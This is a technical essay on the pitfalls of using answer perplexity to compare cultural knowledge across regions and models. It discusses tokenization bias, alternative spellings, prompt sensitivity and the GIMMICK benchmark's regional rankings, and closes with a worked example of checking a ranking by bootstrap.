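A model that had learned the true probabilities of text would give "hello" the same probability whether its tokenizer kept the word whole or split it into "he" and "llo". *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures how far real models depart from this ideal. Common tokenizer algorithms build their vocabulary by adding one string at a time until it reaches a fixed size. The last strings added should resemble those that just missed the cutoff, so comparing the two groups estimates how much keeping a string whole changes its probability.

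Models with 850 million parameters assigned a string about 2.7 times more probability when it was one token than when it was two. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, the factor reached 17. The total log-probability therefore depends on the tokenizer too. However, these models were smaller than any in GIMMICK, and the estimates are averages over many strings.

Splitting a name into more tokens can lower its perplexity, and so improve the score, even when the model becomes less likely to give the name. Suppose a name has a probability of 0.01 as a single token, which is a perplexity of 100. If splitting it in two makes it 2.7 times less probable, its probability falls to 0.0037. Its perplexity also falls, to 16, because the program now averages the log probability over two tokens.

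Dividing by bytes prevents this, because the number of bytes stays the same. But Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer, even when the model has learned nothing. They considered untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability. Each token then costs log₂ V bits, so:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer tokens but raises the average loss per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the total loss (the number of tokens times the average loss per token) is lowest for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

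They also scored such models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 81 vocabularies of 256 to about a million tokens. Bits per byte for the correct option's letter ranged from 4.34 to 10.00. With the largest vocabulary, a space and a letter form a single two-byte token that takes 20 bits to encode, which gives 10 bits per byte. Accuracy was 22.95% with every vocabulary, because the models gave all the letters equal probability and the program then selected the first option, which is correct on that share of the questions.

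Schaeffer and Koyejo used 85 models that Meister had trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. They calculated each model's bits per byte on benchmark problems together with their reference answers, and compared it with the model's benchmark score. If lower bits per byte reliably meant better performance, the correlation would be close to −1. It was −0.30 on the word problems of GSM8K, −0.28 and −0.22 on two programming tests, and +0.02 on a grammar test. Random variation between training runs accounts for much of the spread in the scores, which would weaken any correlation.

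The format term may be another cause. In a further test of 49 released models, it accounted for most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers. It does not affect which option the model chooses.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can have three desirable properties at once: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions always get identical scores, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the last property. Evaluators can still use it to find which model encodes an answer in the fewest bits, but they can't assume that this model has more cultural knowledge than the others.

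### Several names for one thing

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so each name for a thing leaves less probability for its other names. Holtzman and colleagues called this surface form competition. In one of their questions, a man wants to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model is likely to give a higher probability to "Bathtub", which is equally sensible but not on the list. Another question is which nation in North America is the most populous. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "Canada" the higher probability when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A.".

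Cultural terms are especially prone to this problem because many come from languages written in other scripts and have several English spellings. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, mention a Tunisian sports club whose Arabic name can be transliterated as "Mzilla" or "Mdhilla". Both are valid, but Tunisians write "Mdhilla".

The oud, an Arab lute, has at least three spellings. With invented probabilities, and assuming that each spelling is one token, the scores might be:

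| Reference answer | Probability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oud | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Ud | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Aoud | 0.10 | 10.0 |

The model gives the correct instrument, the oud, a total probability of 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60 across its three spellings. An instrument with the same probability and one spelling would have a perplexity of 1.7. The oud's perplexity is two to six times as high, depending on which spelling the benchmark uses.

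Accepting several answers corrects this, as long as the evaluator adds their probabilities. If she averaged the three perplexities instead, she would get 6.1, and every rare spelling she added to the list would make the score worse. She also has to make sure that no accepted form begins with another, or the program will count some replies twice. The sum has no token count, so total log-probability (here 0.74 bits) is a better measure than perplexity.

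The error can also be bounded without a complete list of names. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that unlisted names can't change which option wins a multiple-choice question if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. A similar argument works for open questions. If "Oud" has a probability of 0.30 and the wrong answer "Guitar" has 0.35, at most 0.35 is left for other names of the oud, so the instrument's total probability is between 0.30 and 0.65.

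Databases can supply some of the alternative names. *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023) takes them from Wikidata and combines them with several phrasings of each fact. But a database probably lists more names for a famous festival than for an obscure one, so adding these names may help most where the model already does well.

Inflection also creates variants of the same answer. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) studies a translated version of LAMA in which the answers are always in their dictionary form. In Russian, for example, "Stockholm" needs a different ending after "was born in". Semenov and Sennrich had Llama-2 7B rank the correct answers among up to 50 wrong ones in Russian, Czech, Ukrainian and Croatian. On average, the correctly inflected form ranked about six to nine places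 above the dictionary form of the same name.

Rewording the question also mattered. Semenov and Sennrich replaced sentences assembled from templates with Google's translations of whole sentences. The share of facts for which the model ranked a correct answer first then rose from 58% to 67% in Czech and from 51% to 59% in Russian, but hardly changed in Croatian. An evaluator who used only the templates would have underestimated what the model knew in Czech and Russian.

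Names in the question can have the same effect as names in the answer. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), changing only the name of a question's subject switched some answers between right and wrong in every class of model tested. Differences in punctuation, capitals or accents had little effect, while alternative names and abbreviations had much more. Adding up the probabilities of the accepted answers can't correct for a name in the question that the model doesn't recognize.

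To correct for wording without a list of names, Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". The resulting score is close to the gain from context, and it reduces the penalty on rare forms such as "U.S. of A." For the largest GPT-3, this method raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7% but lowered it on ARC Easy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

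### Bare answers and full sentences

A chat model that usually replies in sentences gives a bare name a low probability even when it can answer the question correctly. Kim and Kang (2026) measured how large this effect can be in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They gave five open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) questions from four English datasets and asked for only a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each model's answer fixed and scored it again after other prompts.

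The same model scored the same answers after two different prompts. The score, which is the inverse of perplexity, averaged 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers and 0.149 after a prompt containing only the question and the word "Answer:". For a single answer, those values correspond to perplexities of 1.4 and 6.7.

The prompt also affected whether the score could separate right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than guessing.

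| Text before the answer | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.568 |
| Question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.549 |
| The same, with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 |
| The full original prompt, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.757 |

The instruction to be brief made a large difference, while the position of the word "Answer:" hardly mattered. When the prompt contained only the question, perplexity was almost useless for telling which of a model's answers were correct. The effect was weaker in base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants.

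When Kim and Kang scored the datasets' reference answers instead of the models' own, the average fell by 0.458 after the original prompt but by only 0.048 after the bare question. The larger fall is partly due to missing knowledge, because the models' own answers were often wrong, and partly due to wording, because a model gives more probability to the phrasing it would have generated itself.

Asking the model how confident it is in a given answer still leaves the result dependent on wording. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative, even though both were correct.

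A fixed lead-in, like the short reply in ElephantBench, is a more direct remedy. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, using the phrase "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They checked whether the model's most probable next token was one of the option letters.

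For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the most probable token was an option letter on only 2.4% of questions without the lead-in and on 100% with it. The share of questions on which that token was the correct letter rose from 2.2% to 96.9%. This rise did not come from better knowledge of science, because even without the lead-in the model was right on 97.1% of the questions when Cappelletti and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the option letters.

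The same phrase works better for some models than for others. On MMLU, it raised the share of valid first tokens from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Comparing the two models by the probability of the correct letter would therefore partly measure how well the phrase suited each model.

Format can reverse a ranking. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports older chat models' MMLU accuracy, calculated from both first-token probabilities and written answers. Llama 2 13B led Gemma 7B by 40.2% to 30.2% on first tokens but trailed it by 47.6% to 50.8% on written answers.

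An evaluator can test a lead-in by letting each model continue from it and counting how often the model gives a name immediately. If one model does so 95% of the time and another 40%, their perplexities are not yet comparable.

### Arabic names and local languages

The number of tokens in a name can also affect how well a model handles the name itself. Naous and Xu gave models a text that mentioned a place, person, dish or other entity and asked them to extract it. Some entities were Arab and others Western, and each text existed in Arabic and English. The accuracies of Llama 3.3 70B, in percent, included:

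| Entities | Arabic text | English text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arab locations | 80.7 | 98.6 |
| Western locations | 95.6 | 99.9 |
| Arab women's names | 63.4 | 99.9 |
| Western women's names | 77.4 | 99.1 |

The large gaps in Arabic nearly disappeared in English. Naous and Xu trace much of the difference to Arabic names that are also ordinary words. "Makloube", for example, is a dish, but the word also means "flipped" in Arabic. Western names written in Arabic letters rarely have a second meaning. Among frequently mentioned Arab locations, the largest models extracted about 70% of those with a second meaning and close to 90% of the others.

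Models were least accurate on names that the tokenizer kept as a single token, especially names with several meanings. Accuracy improved when a name was split into more tokens. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which keep more common words whole, also did worse on single-token names. Those models differ in other ways too, so the vocabulary may not be the only cause.

This result is compatible with the finding of Lesci and colleagues that keeping a string as one token makes it more probable, though the two seem to conflict. A string can be probable because it is a common adjective, even if the model fails to recognize it as a dish. Low perplexity on such a name would be weak evidence of cultural knowledge. Naous and Xu measured only extraction in this experiment, so nobody knows how often a name has low perplexity but the model fails to extract it.

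GIMMICK avoids the double meanings by using English, but a model may recall a local fact better in another language. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models on multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. Some questions concerned a local culture, and others needed no local knowledge. A statistical model adjusted for differences in difficulty between questions and placed all the results on one scale of ability, measured in log-odds.

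They then calculated three gaps, each positive if the local language did better. The global gap is the difference between the local language and English on general questions, and the local gap is the same difference on cultural questions. The knowledge gap removes the model's general weakness in the language:

knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

| Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
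| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The global gap averaged −0.79, which would lower a score of 60% correct in English to about 40% in the local language. On cultural questions, models still did slightly better in English than in most local languages, but the difference was much smaller than on general questions. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can often reach local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that poor command of the language hides this advantage.

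Translation could explain part of the result. The general questions were translated from an English exam, while the cultural questions were written in the local language and then translated into English. If translation makes questions a little harder, English has an advantage on the general questions and the local language has one on the cultural questions. This would produce a positive knowledge gap even without any difference in knowledge. Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions, which should have reduced the problem. The problem is hardest to avoid with cultural terms, because a festival's name may be common in Nepali text and almost absent from English text.

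Zhang and colleagues also tried using the probabilities of the options instead of counting each answer as right or wrong. The probabilities predicted results on held-out questions less accurately, perhaps because they were noisy and poorly calibrated.

An evaluator can't decide which language to test in by comparing answer perplexities, because the answers are different strings in each language. A festival's Nepali and English names differ in their number of tokens and bytes and in their competing spellings. Accuracy on well-checked translations is easier to compare, although it has the problems just described.

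### Which comparisons stay fair

Perplexity is most reliable for comparing models when the reference answers, tokenizer and prompt are the same for all of them. Every model is then scored on the same tokens, so long names and odd spellings affect them all. Differences in format can remain, because one model may answer in a single word where another writes a sentence. A lead-in that works for all the models removes most of that difference.

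Comparisons between cultures use different answers for each region, so wording, length and tokenization can affect the scores. An evaluator could compare answers of the same type and token length, add up the probabilities of all accepted names for each answer, and subtract the score the answer gets when the model isn't shown the picture. Each step makes the comparison fairer, but either reduces the number of usable questions or requires the evaluator to justify more choices. If a small difference between two regions remains, it could still plausibly be due to the names themselves.

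In GIMMICK, Eastern Europe had one of the two highest perplexities in the 2B Qwen2-VL model but a low one in the 7B and 72B models. The three models share a tokenizer, so long or unusual names can't explain this difference by themselves. They could explain it only in combination with something that changes with model size, such as the ability to complete a rare name after its first token.

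## Why rankings from small models are unreliable

Schneider and colleagues attributed the 2B model's unusual ranking of regions to brittleness, which could mean several problems with different remedies. A few extreme answers may have dominated the averages, the perplexities may depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, or the model may fail to connect a photograph with a name it has learned. Small size alone doesn't explain the ranking, because developers get useful results from the answer probabilities of much smaller models.

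### The effect of one extreme answer

If the regional averages are arithmetic means, a single answer can decide a region's rank. Suppose one of the 347 reference answers for Eastern Europe has an average negative log-likelihood of 12 per token, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity is e¹², or about 163,000. That answer alone would add about 469 to the region's average, and the axis of GIMMICK's chart ends at 600.

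| Average negative log-likelihood (nats) | Perplexity | Added to a mean over 347 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 403 | 1 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 9 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 63 |
| 12 | 162,755 | 469 |

The geometric mean would hardly change. Raising one answer from 3 nats to 12 multiplies it by e^(9/347), an increase of about 3%.

An extreme answer could also explain why the anomaly is missing from the larger models. If the 7B model scored the same answer at 8 nats, the answer would add only 9 to Eastern Europe's mean perplexity. For a one-token answer, that is a rise in probability from about 6 in a million to 1 in 3,000. Neither model would be likely to give the answer, so accuracy would stay the same while the region's mean perplexity fell by 460.

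If the averages count shared questions in every region they belong to, such an answer would probably be to one of the 302 questions that belong only to Eastern Europe. Schneider and colleagues report that the region shares 45 of its 347 questions with other regions, including 38 with the West. A 12-nat answer to one of those 38 would add 571 to the West's mean perplexity, but the West was not one of the two regions with the highest perplexity. Sub-Saharan Africa's high perplexity would need a separate explanation, which could be missing knowledge, since the model's accuracy was also lowest there.

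This explanation is possible but unproven. Schneider and colleagues don't say which mean they used, and a geometric mean would rule it out. An average of 12 nats is also unusual for a long name, because its later tokens are normally easy to predict. Anyone with the per-question scores could check the explanation by recalculating the averages without the highest few.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

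In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, the difference between a model's accuracy with the best and worst prompt formats when only the format changes. According to *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), this difference reached 76 percentage points, and neither larger models nor worked examples in the prompt solved the problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a later study of 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the prompts changed the ranking of the models as well as their scores.

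More recent measurements conflict on whether small models are worse affected. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested vision-language models on multiple-choice questions with 61 different prompts. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three sizes of InternVL2.5 on MMStar, a visual reasoning test. The trimmed mean is the average over the prompts after removing the highest and lowest 10% of scores.

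| Model | Simplest prompt | Trimmed mean | One role-play prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2.5 1B | 50.0 | 43.6 | 28.7 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 62.5 | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| InternVL2.5 38B | 68.5 | 67.2 | 67.9 |

The role-play prompt lowered the 1B model's score by 21 points and the other two models' scores by less than one. Much of the 1B model's drop did not reflect a lack of knowledge, because it often copied the placeholder "$LETTER" from the instructions instead of replacing it with an option's letter. A model can also be sensitive to prompts because it follows instructions too well. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 28.3% when it was prompted to act as a careless student.

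Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, changed only the labels of the options and the punctuation around them. This gave 48 formats with the same meaning. On V*Bench, a test of finding details in images, the lowest and highest accuracies were:

| Model | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Range (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
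| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 72.65 | 81.71 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 78.85 | 81.54 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.31 | 36.25 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.78 | 47.65 | 5.9 |

The larger model was steadier in one family and less steady in the other. In 7 of the 48 formats, the 7B Qwen model beat the 32B one. On another test, changing the format moved one model from sixth to first among seven. This was partly because some tokenizers merge an option's letter with the bracket before it, so the letter the model has to output never appears in the prompt as a separate token. This can't happen in GIMMICK's open questions, which have no lettered options.

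Results from text-only tests are just as mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that smaller models are more sensitive to the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten models and found no dependable relation between size and sensitivity in the range from about 1 to 8 billion parameters. On SST-2, a sentiment test, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 20 points for Llama 3.2 1B, 3 points for Qwen2.5 3B and 92 points for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A 2B model may well be sensitive to its prompt, but an evaluator has to test that model to find out.

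Most of those studies measured accuracy. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied the log-probability of the correct answer, which is closer to answer perplexity. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests, and used eleven models with at most 4 billion parameters. Their analysis treats a prompt as a vector h, the model's internal representation of the text. For two prompts that are close together, the difference in log-probability has an approximate upper limit:

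|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ × ‖Δh‖

The first factor on the right is how steeply the log-probability changes with the representation, and the second is the distance between the two representations. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between representations of prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. A high limit doesn't by itself cause a large difference, so Liu and Chu also set the distance to zero at a chosen layer, which reduced the sensitivity.

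They then tested whether the template or the question explained more of the variation in the correct answer's logit, which is its score before softmax. The template explained more in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. This result probably overstates the problem for cultural names. If a template raised every token's logit equally, the change would count as variation even though softmax would leave the probabilities the same. The correct answers were also option letters, which differ much less from one question to the next than "Tar" and "Cherry Queen" do.

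A prompt that makes every answer less likely doesn't always change the order of the regions, but it can if their answers differ in length. Suppose a new prompt makes the model five times less likely to start with a bare name. The perplexity of a one-token answer rises by a factor of five, while that of a four-token answer rises by a factor of only about 1.5, the fourth root of five. A region with many short names would then drop in the ranking. To attribute the 2B anomaly to the prompt, an evaluator would need to show that Eastern Europe's rank changes when the wording changes.

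### Knowledge that a small model does not use

*CultureForest* (June 2026) is a benchmark that separates having cultural knowledge from using it. It has 5,378 questions about everyday behavior in 53 countries and regions, and each question depends on three norms. One such norm is that bargaining is acceptable and common in Afghan business meetings. In the medium-difficulty version, the model reads a situation and four possible actions, only one of which respects all three norms. It judges each action separately and must get all four judgments right.

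A norm counts as known if the model labels the norm true and its negation false. The chance of a correct answer then splits into two parts:

P(correct) = Σ P(correct | k norms known) × P(k norms known), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

The Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters had nearly the same accuracy on questions where they knew at least two of the norms as on the rest. Models with 4 billion or more parameters showed a clear difference and also knew more of the norms. Writing the norms into the prompt helped too, and the benefit grew with model size before leveling off.

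*CultureForest* interprets this as evidence that the smallest models have relevant knowledge but can't use it. Another possible explanation is that the task was too hard for these models whatever they knew. With reasoning on, the 0.8B model got 7.3% of the medium questions right, compared with the 6.25% expected from flipping a coin for each of the four judgments. A third possibility is that the check for knowledge was unreliable in small models. A model that guessed every label would pass the check for a quarter of the norms, and would therefore appear to know at least two of the three norms on 16% of the questions.

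Naming an instrument takes less reasoning than judging four actions, so the result applies to GIMMICK only by analogy. A model would fail in a similar way if it had learned the name "Tar" from text but got little help from a photograph of one. Its perplexities would mostly reflect how common the reference answers are in writing, and a region with rarer names would rank low. The 2B model improved on Eastern Europe when a hint named the country, which fits this explanation because the hint supplied information the model hadn't extracted from the picture.

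Rescoring the answers without the photographs would test the idea. If the 2B model ranked the regions in the same order either way, its ranking would mainly reflect names. If Eastern Europe dropped only when the photographs were present, the cause would have to be how the model handles those images.

### Where the scores of small models work well

The strongest evidence in favor of small models comes from Heineman and colleagues, who studied how developers choose training data. Training a large model on every candidate dataset costs too much, so developers train small models and hope that the best dataset for a small model is also the best for a large one. Heineman and colleagues tested this on 25 datasets, which make 300 pairs. For each pair, they used models with 150 million parameters to predict which dataset would produce the better model with 1 billion parameters. They call the share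 of correct predictions decision accuracy.

They define a benchmark's signal as the difference between the highest and lowest model scores, divided by the mean score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores. For example, if three models score 30%, 32% and 34%, the signal is 4/32, or 0.125. If one of them scores 31%, 32% and 33% at its last three checkpoints, the noise is 1/32, or 0.031, and the ratio of signal to noise is 4. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal and noise each correlated only weakly with it.

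Heineman and colleagues then replaced each benchmark's usual metric, such as accuracy, with bits per byte on the correct answers. This improved decision accuracy on 90.0% of the 30 benchmarks. They also fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's score from the scores of smaller ones. The new metric reduced the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score on 73.3% of the benchmarks.

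| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual metric → bits per byte (%) | Scaling-law error, usual metric → bits per byte (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 68.3 → 85.3 | 2.5 → 0.5 |
| Jeopardy | 82.0 → 83.0 | 3.5 → 18.6 |
| HellaSwag | 74.3 → 95.3 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 83.3 → 95.0 | 9.7 → 2.1 |
| PIQA | 73.3 → 72.7 | 0.5 → 1.3 |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0 → 90.0 | 11.9 → 1.9 |

The gains were largest on tasks that the small models could hardly do. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy was no better than chance at picking the better dataset, while bits per byte was right for nine pairs in ten. Results were more mixed on TriviaQA and Jeopardy, the tasks closest to a test of cultural recall. Bits per byte helped a great deal on TriviaQA, but on Jeopardy it barely improved the choice between datasets and made the scaling-law predictions much worse.

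The formula for decision accuracy uses the same metric for the small and large models. If Heineman and colleagues applied it as written, the 90.0% means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones, but not necessarily which model answers more questions correctly. Their measure of noise also covers only changes during training, and they leave noise from the evaluation setup, which would include the choice of prompt, to future work.

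The Allen Institute for AI, where Heineman and colleagues work, used the measure while developing its own models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute divided its benchmarks into two suites. The "Base Easy" suite uses bits per byte on reference answers and guides decisions based on small models, with up to about 1 billion parameters. The "Base Main" suite uses ordinary metrics and guides decisions about the final models. The institute ran the easy suite on 25 of its earlier models to check that it could distinguish between small models, and used 70 other open-weight models to study what happens at larger scales.

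The institute also removed benchmarks that were too noisy, such as BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which models tended to swing between answering mostly "yes" and mostly "no" during training. The institute replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where it could, and left a noisy programming test out of the averages so that it wouldn't dominate them. Its new "masked perplexity" counts only the tokens that are difficult to learn. A cultural benchmark could do the same to keep the predictable end of a long name from lowering the name's perplexity.

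### Comparing models and comparing regions

Models with far fewer than 2 billion parameters can give useful rankings, while the 2B model in GIMMICK gave a doubtful one. This is probably because Heineman and colleagues ranked models on the same answers, whereas GIMMICK ranked groups of different answers within one model.

A simple equation shows why this matters. Let s(m, i) be the average negative log-likelihood per token that model m gives to answer i, and split it into three parts:

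s(m, i) = a(m) + d(i) + e(m, i)

Here a(m) is the model's general weakness, and d(i) is the answer's difficulty for every model, including the effects of its length, spelling and rarity. The term e(m, i) covers anything specific to this model and this answer, such as a fact that this model has learned and others haven't. When an evaluator compares two models on the same answers, d(i) cancels because it appears in both averages. If she compares two regions within one model, a(m) cancels, but the difference in wording between the two sets of answers still affects the result.

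Suppose one model scores a Western answer at 2 nats and an Eastern European answer at 5, and another model scores them at 3 and 6. The first model is ahead by 1 nat on both. If a more common spelling lowered the Eastern European scores to 4 and 5, the first model would still be ahead by 1 nat, but the gap between the regions would shrink from 3 nats to 2 for both models.

Researchers who compare models by their log-likelihoods remove this shared difficulty. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) uses an earlier method that describes each model by its log-likelihoods on the same set of texts. Before measuring the distance between models, the method subtracts each text's average over the models and each model's average over the texts.

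One could do the same subtraction with the three Qwen2-VL models to test whether the 2B model does worse on Eastern Europe than its general weakness and the difficulty of the names would predict. This would not show which region the 2B model has the most knowledge of, because the subtraction removes any lack of knowledge that all three models share, along with the effect of the wording.

Neither study tested this explanation of the conflict, so it remains an inference. An evaluator could test it by replacing the answers in each region with other accepted names or spellings and scoring them again. If the order of the regions hardly changed, wording would not explain why such rankings are unreliable. A similar test would match the regions by type and length of answer. The explanation would also fail if rankings of models on identical answers were just as unstable when the prompt or the sample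 of questions changed.

The equation doesn't fully explain the 2B anomaly, because d(i) was the same for all three Qwen2-VL models. Either the last term changed with model size, or an arithmetic mean magnified a few high scores. Cancellation works for averages of logarithms, but not for an arithmetic mean of perplexities.

### Checking a ranking

An evaluator can check a regional ranking with a few calculations, and should choose the prompts and averaging rule before seeing the results. In an invented data set, a model answers five questions about each of three regions:

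| Region | Perplexities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coast | 2, 5, 8, 15, 30 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Hills | 3, 6, 16, 20, 4,000 | 809 | 30 | 16 |
| Plains | 10, 25, 32, 60, 120 | 49 | 36 | 32 |

She starts by averaging logarithms or taking medians. A single answer puts Hills far behind the other regions by arithmetic mean, but Hills ranks second by both geometric mean and median.

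Her next step is to find out how much the ranking depends on the choice of questions. She draws five questions at random from each region's five, allowing repeats, so that some questions appear twice and others are missing. She ranks the regions by the medians of the new samples and repeats the process thousands of times. This method is called the bootstrap. Here the data set is small enough to calculate the results exactly:

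| Region | Lowest perplexity | Middle | Highest perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coast | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Hills | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| Plains | 1% | 10% | 89% |

For each region's interval, she can take the narrowest range of ranks that covers at least 90% of the samples. The interval runs from first to second for both Coast and Hills, and from second to third for Plains. Plains is therefore probably the hardest region for the model, but the data don't settle the order of the other two. In a real benchmark with several questions about each tradition, she should draw whole traditions instead of single questions, because a model that does well on one question about a tradition tends to do well on the others.

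She then scores the answers again with a reworded question and with a lead-in such as "Answer:", and compares the medians with accuracy and with the gain from the picture:

| Region | Original prompt | Reworded | Lead-in | Correct answers | Median gain from the picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coast | 8 | 14 | 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 bits |
| Hills | 16 | 11 | 7 | 2 of 5 | 2.8 bits |
| Plains | 32 | 35 | 20 | 0 of 5 | 0.3 bits |

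Plains comes last with every prompt, while Coast and Hills change places once. Accuracy follows the same pattern, but a difference of two correct answers is weak support. The gains show that the answers about Coast are almost as likely without the picture, so their low perplexity may come from common words or informative questions. For Hills, the picture makes a typical answer about seven times more probable, which is better evidence that the model has learned to recognize what the picture shows. Ranking Coast above Hills as the better-known region would therefore be hard to defend.

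For GIMMICK, testing three prompts with and without the photograph would take 13,398 short runs per model. Recalculating the averages and drawing new samples would take no new runs, because both use scores that Schneider and colleagues must already have computed. When a region has 347 questions, any given question is missing from about 37% of the samples. If a single answer caused Eastern Europe's high average, the region's rank would therefore differ sharply between samples that include that answer and samples that don't.
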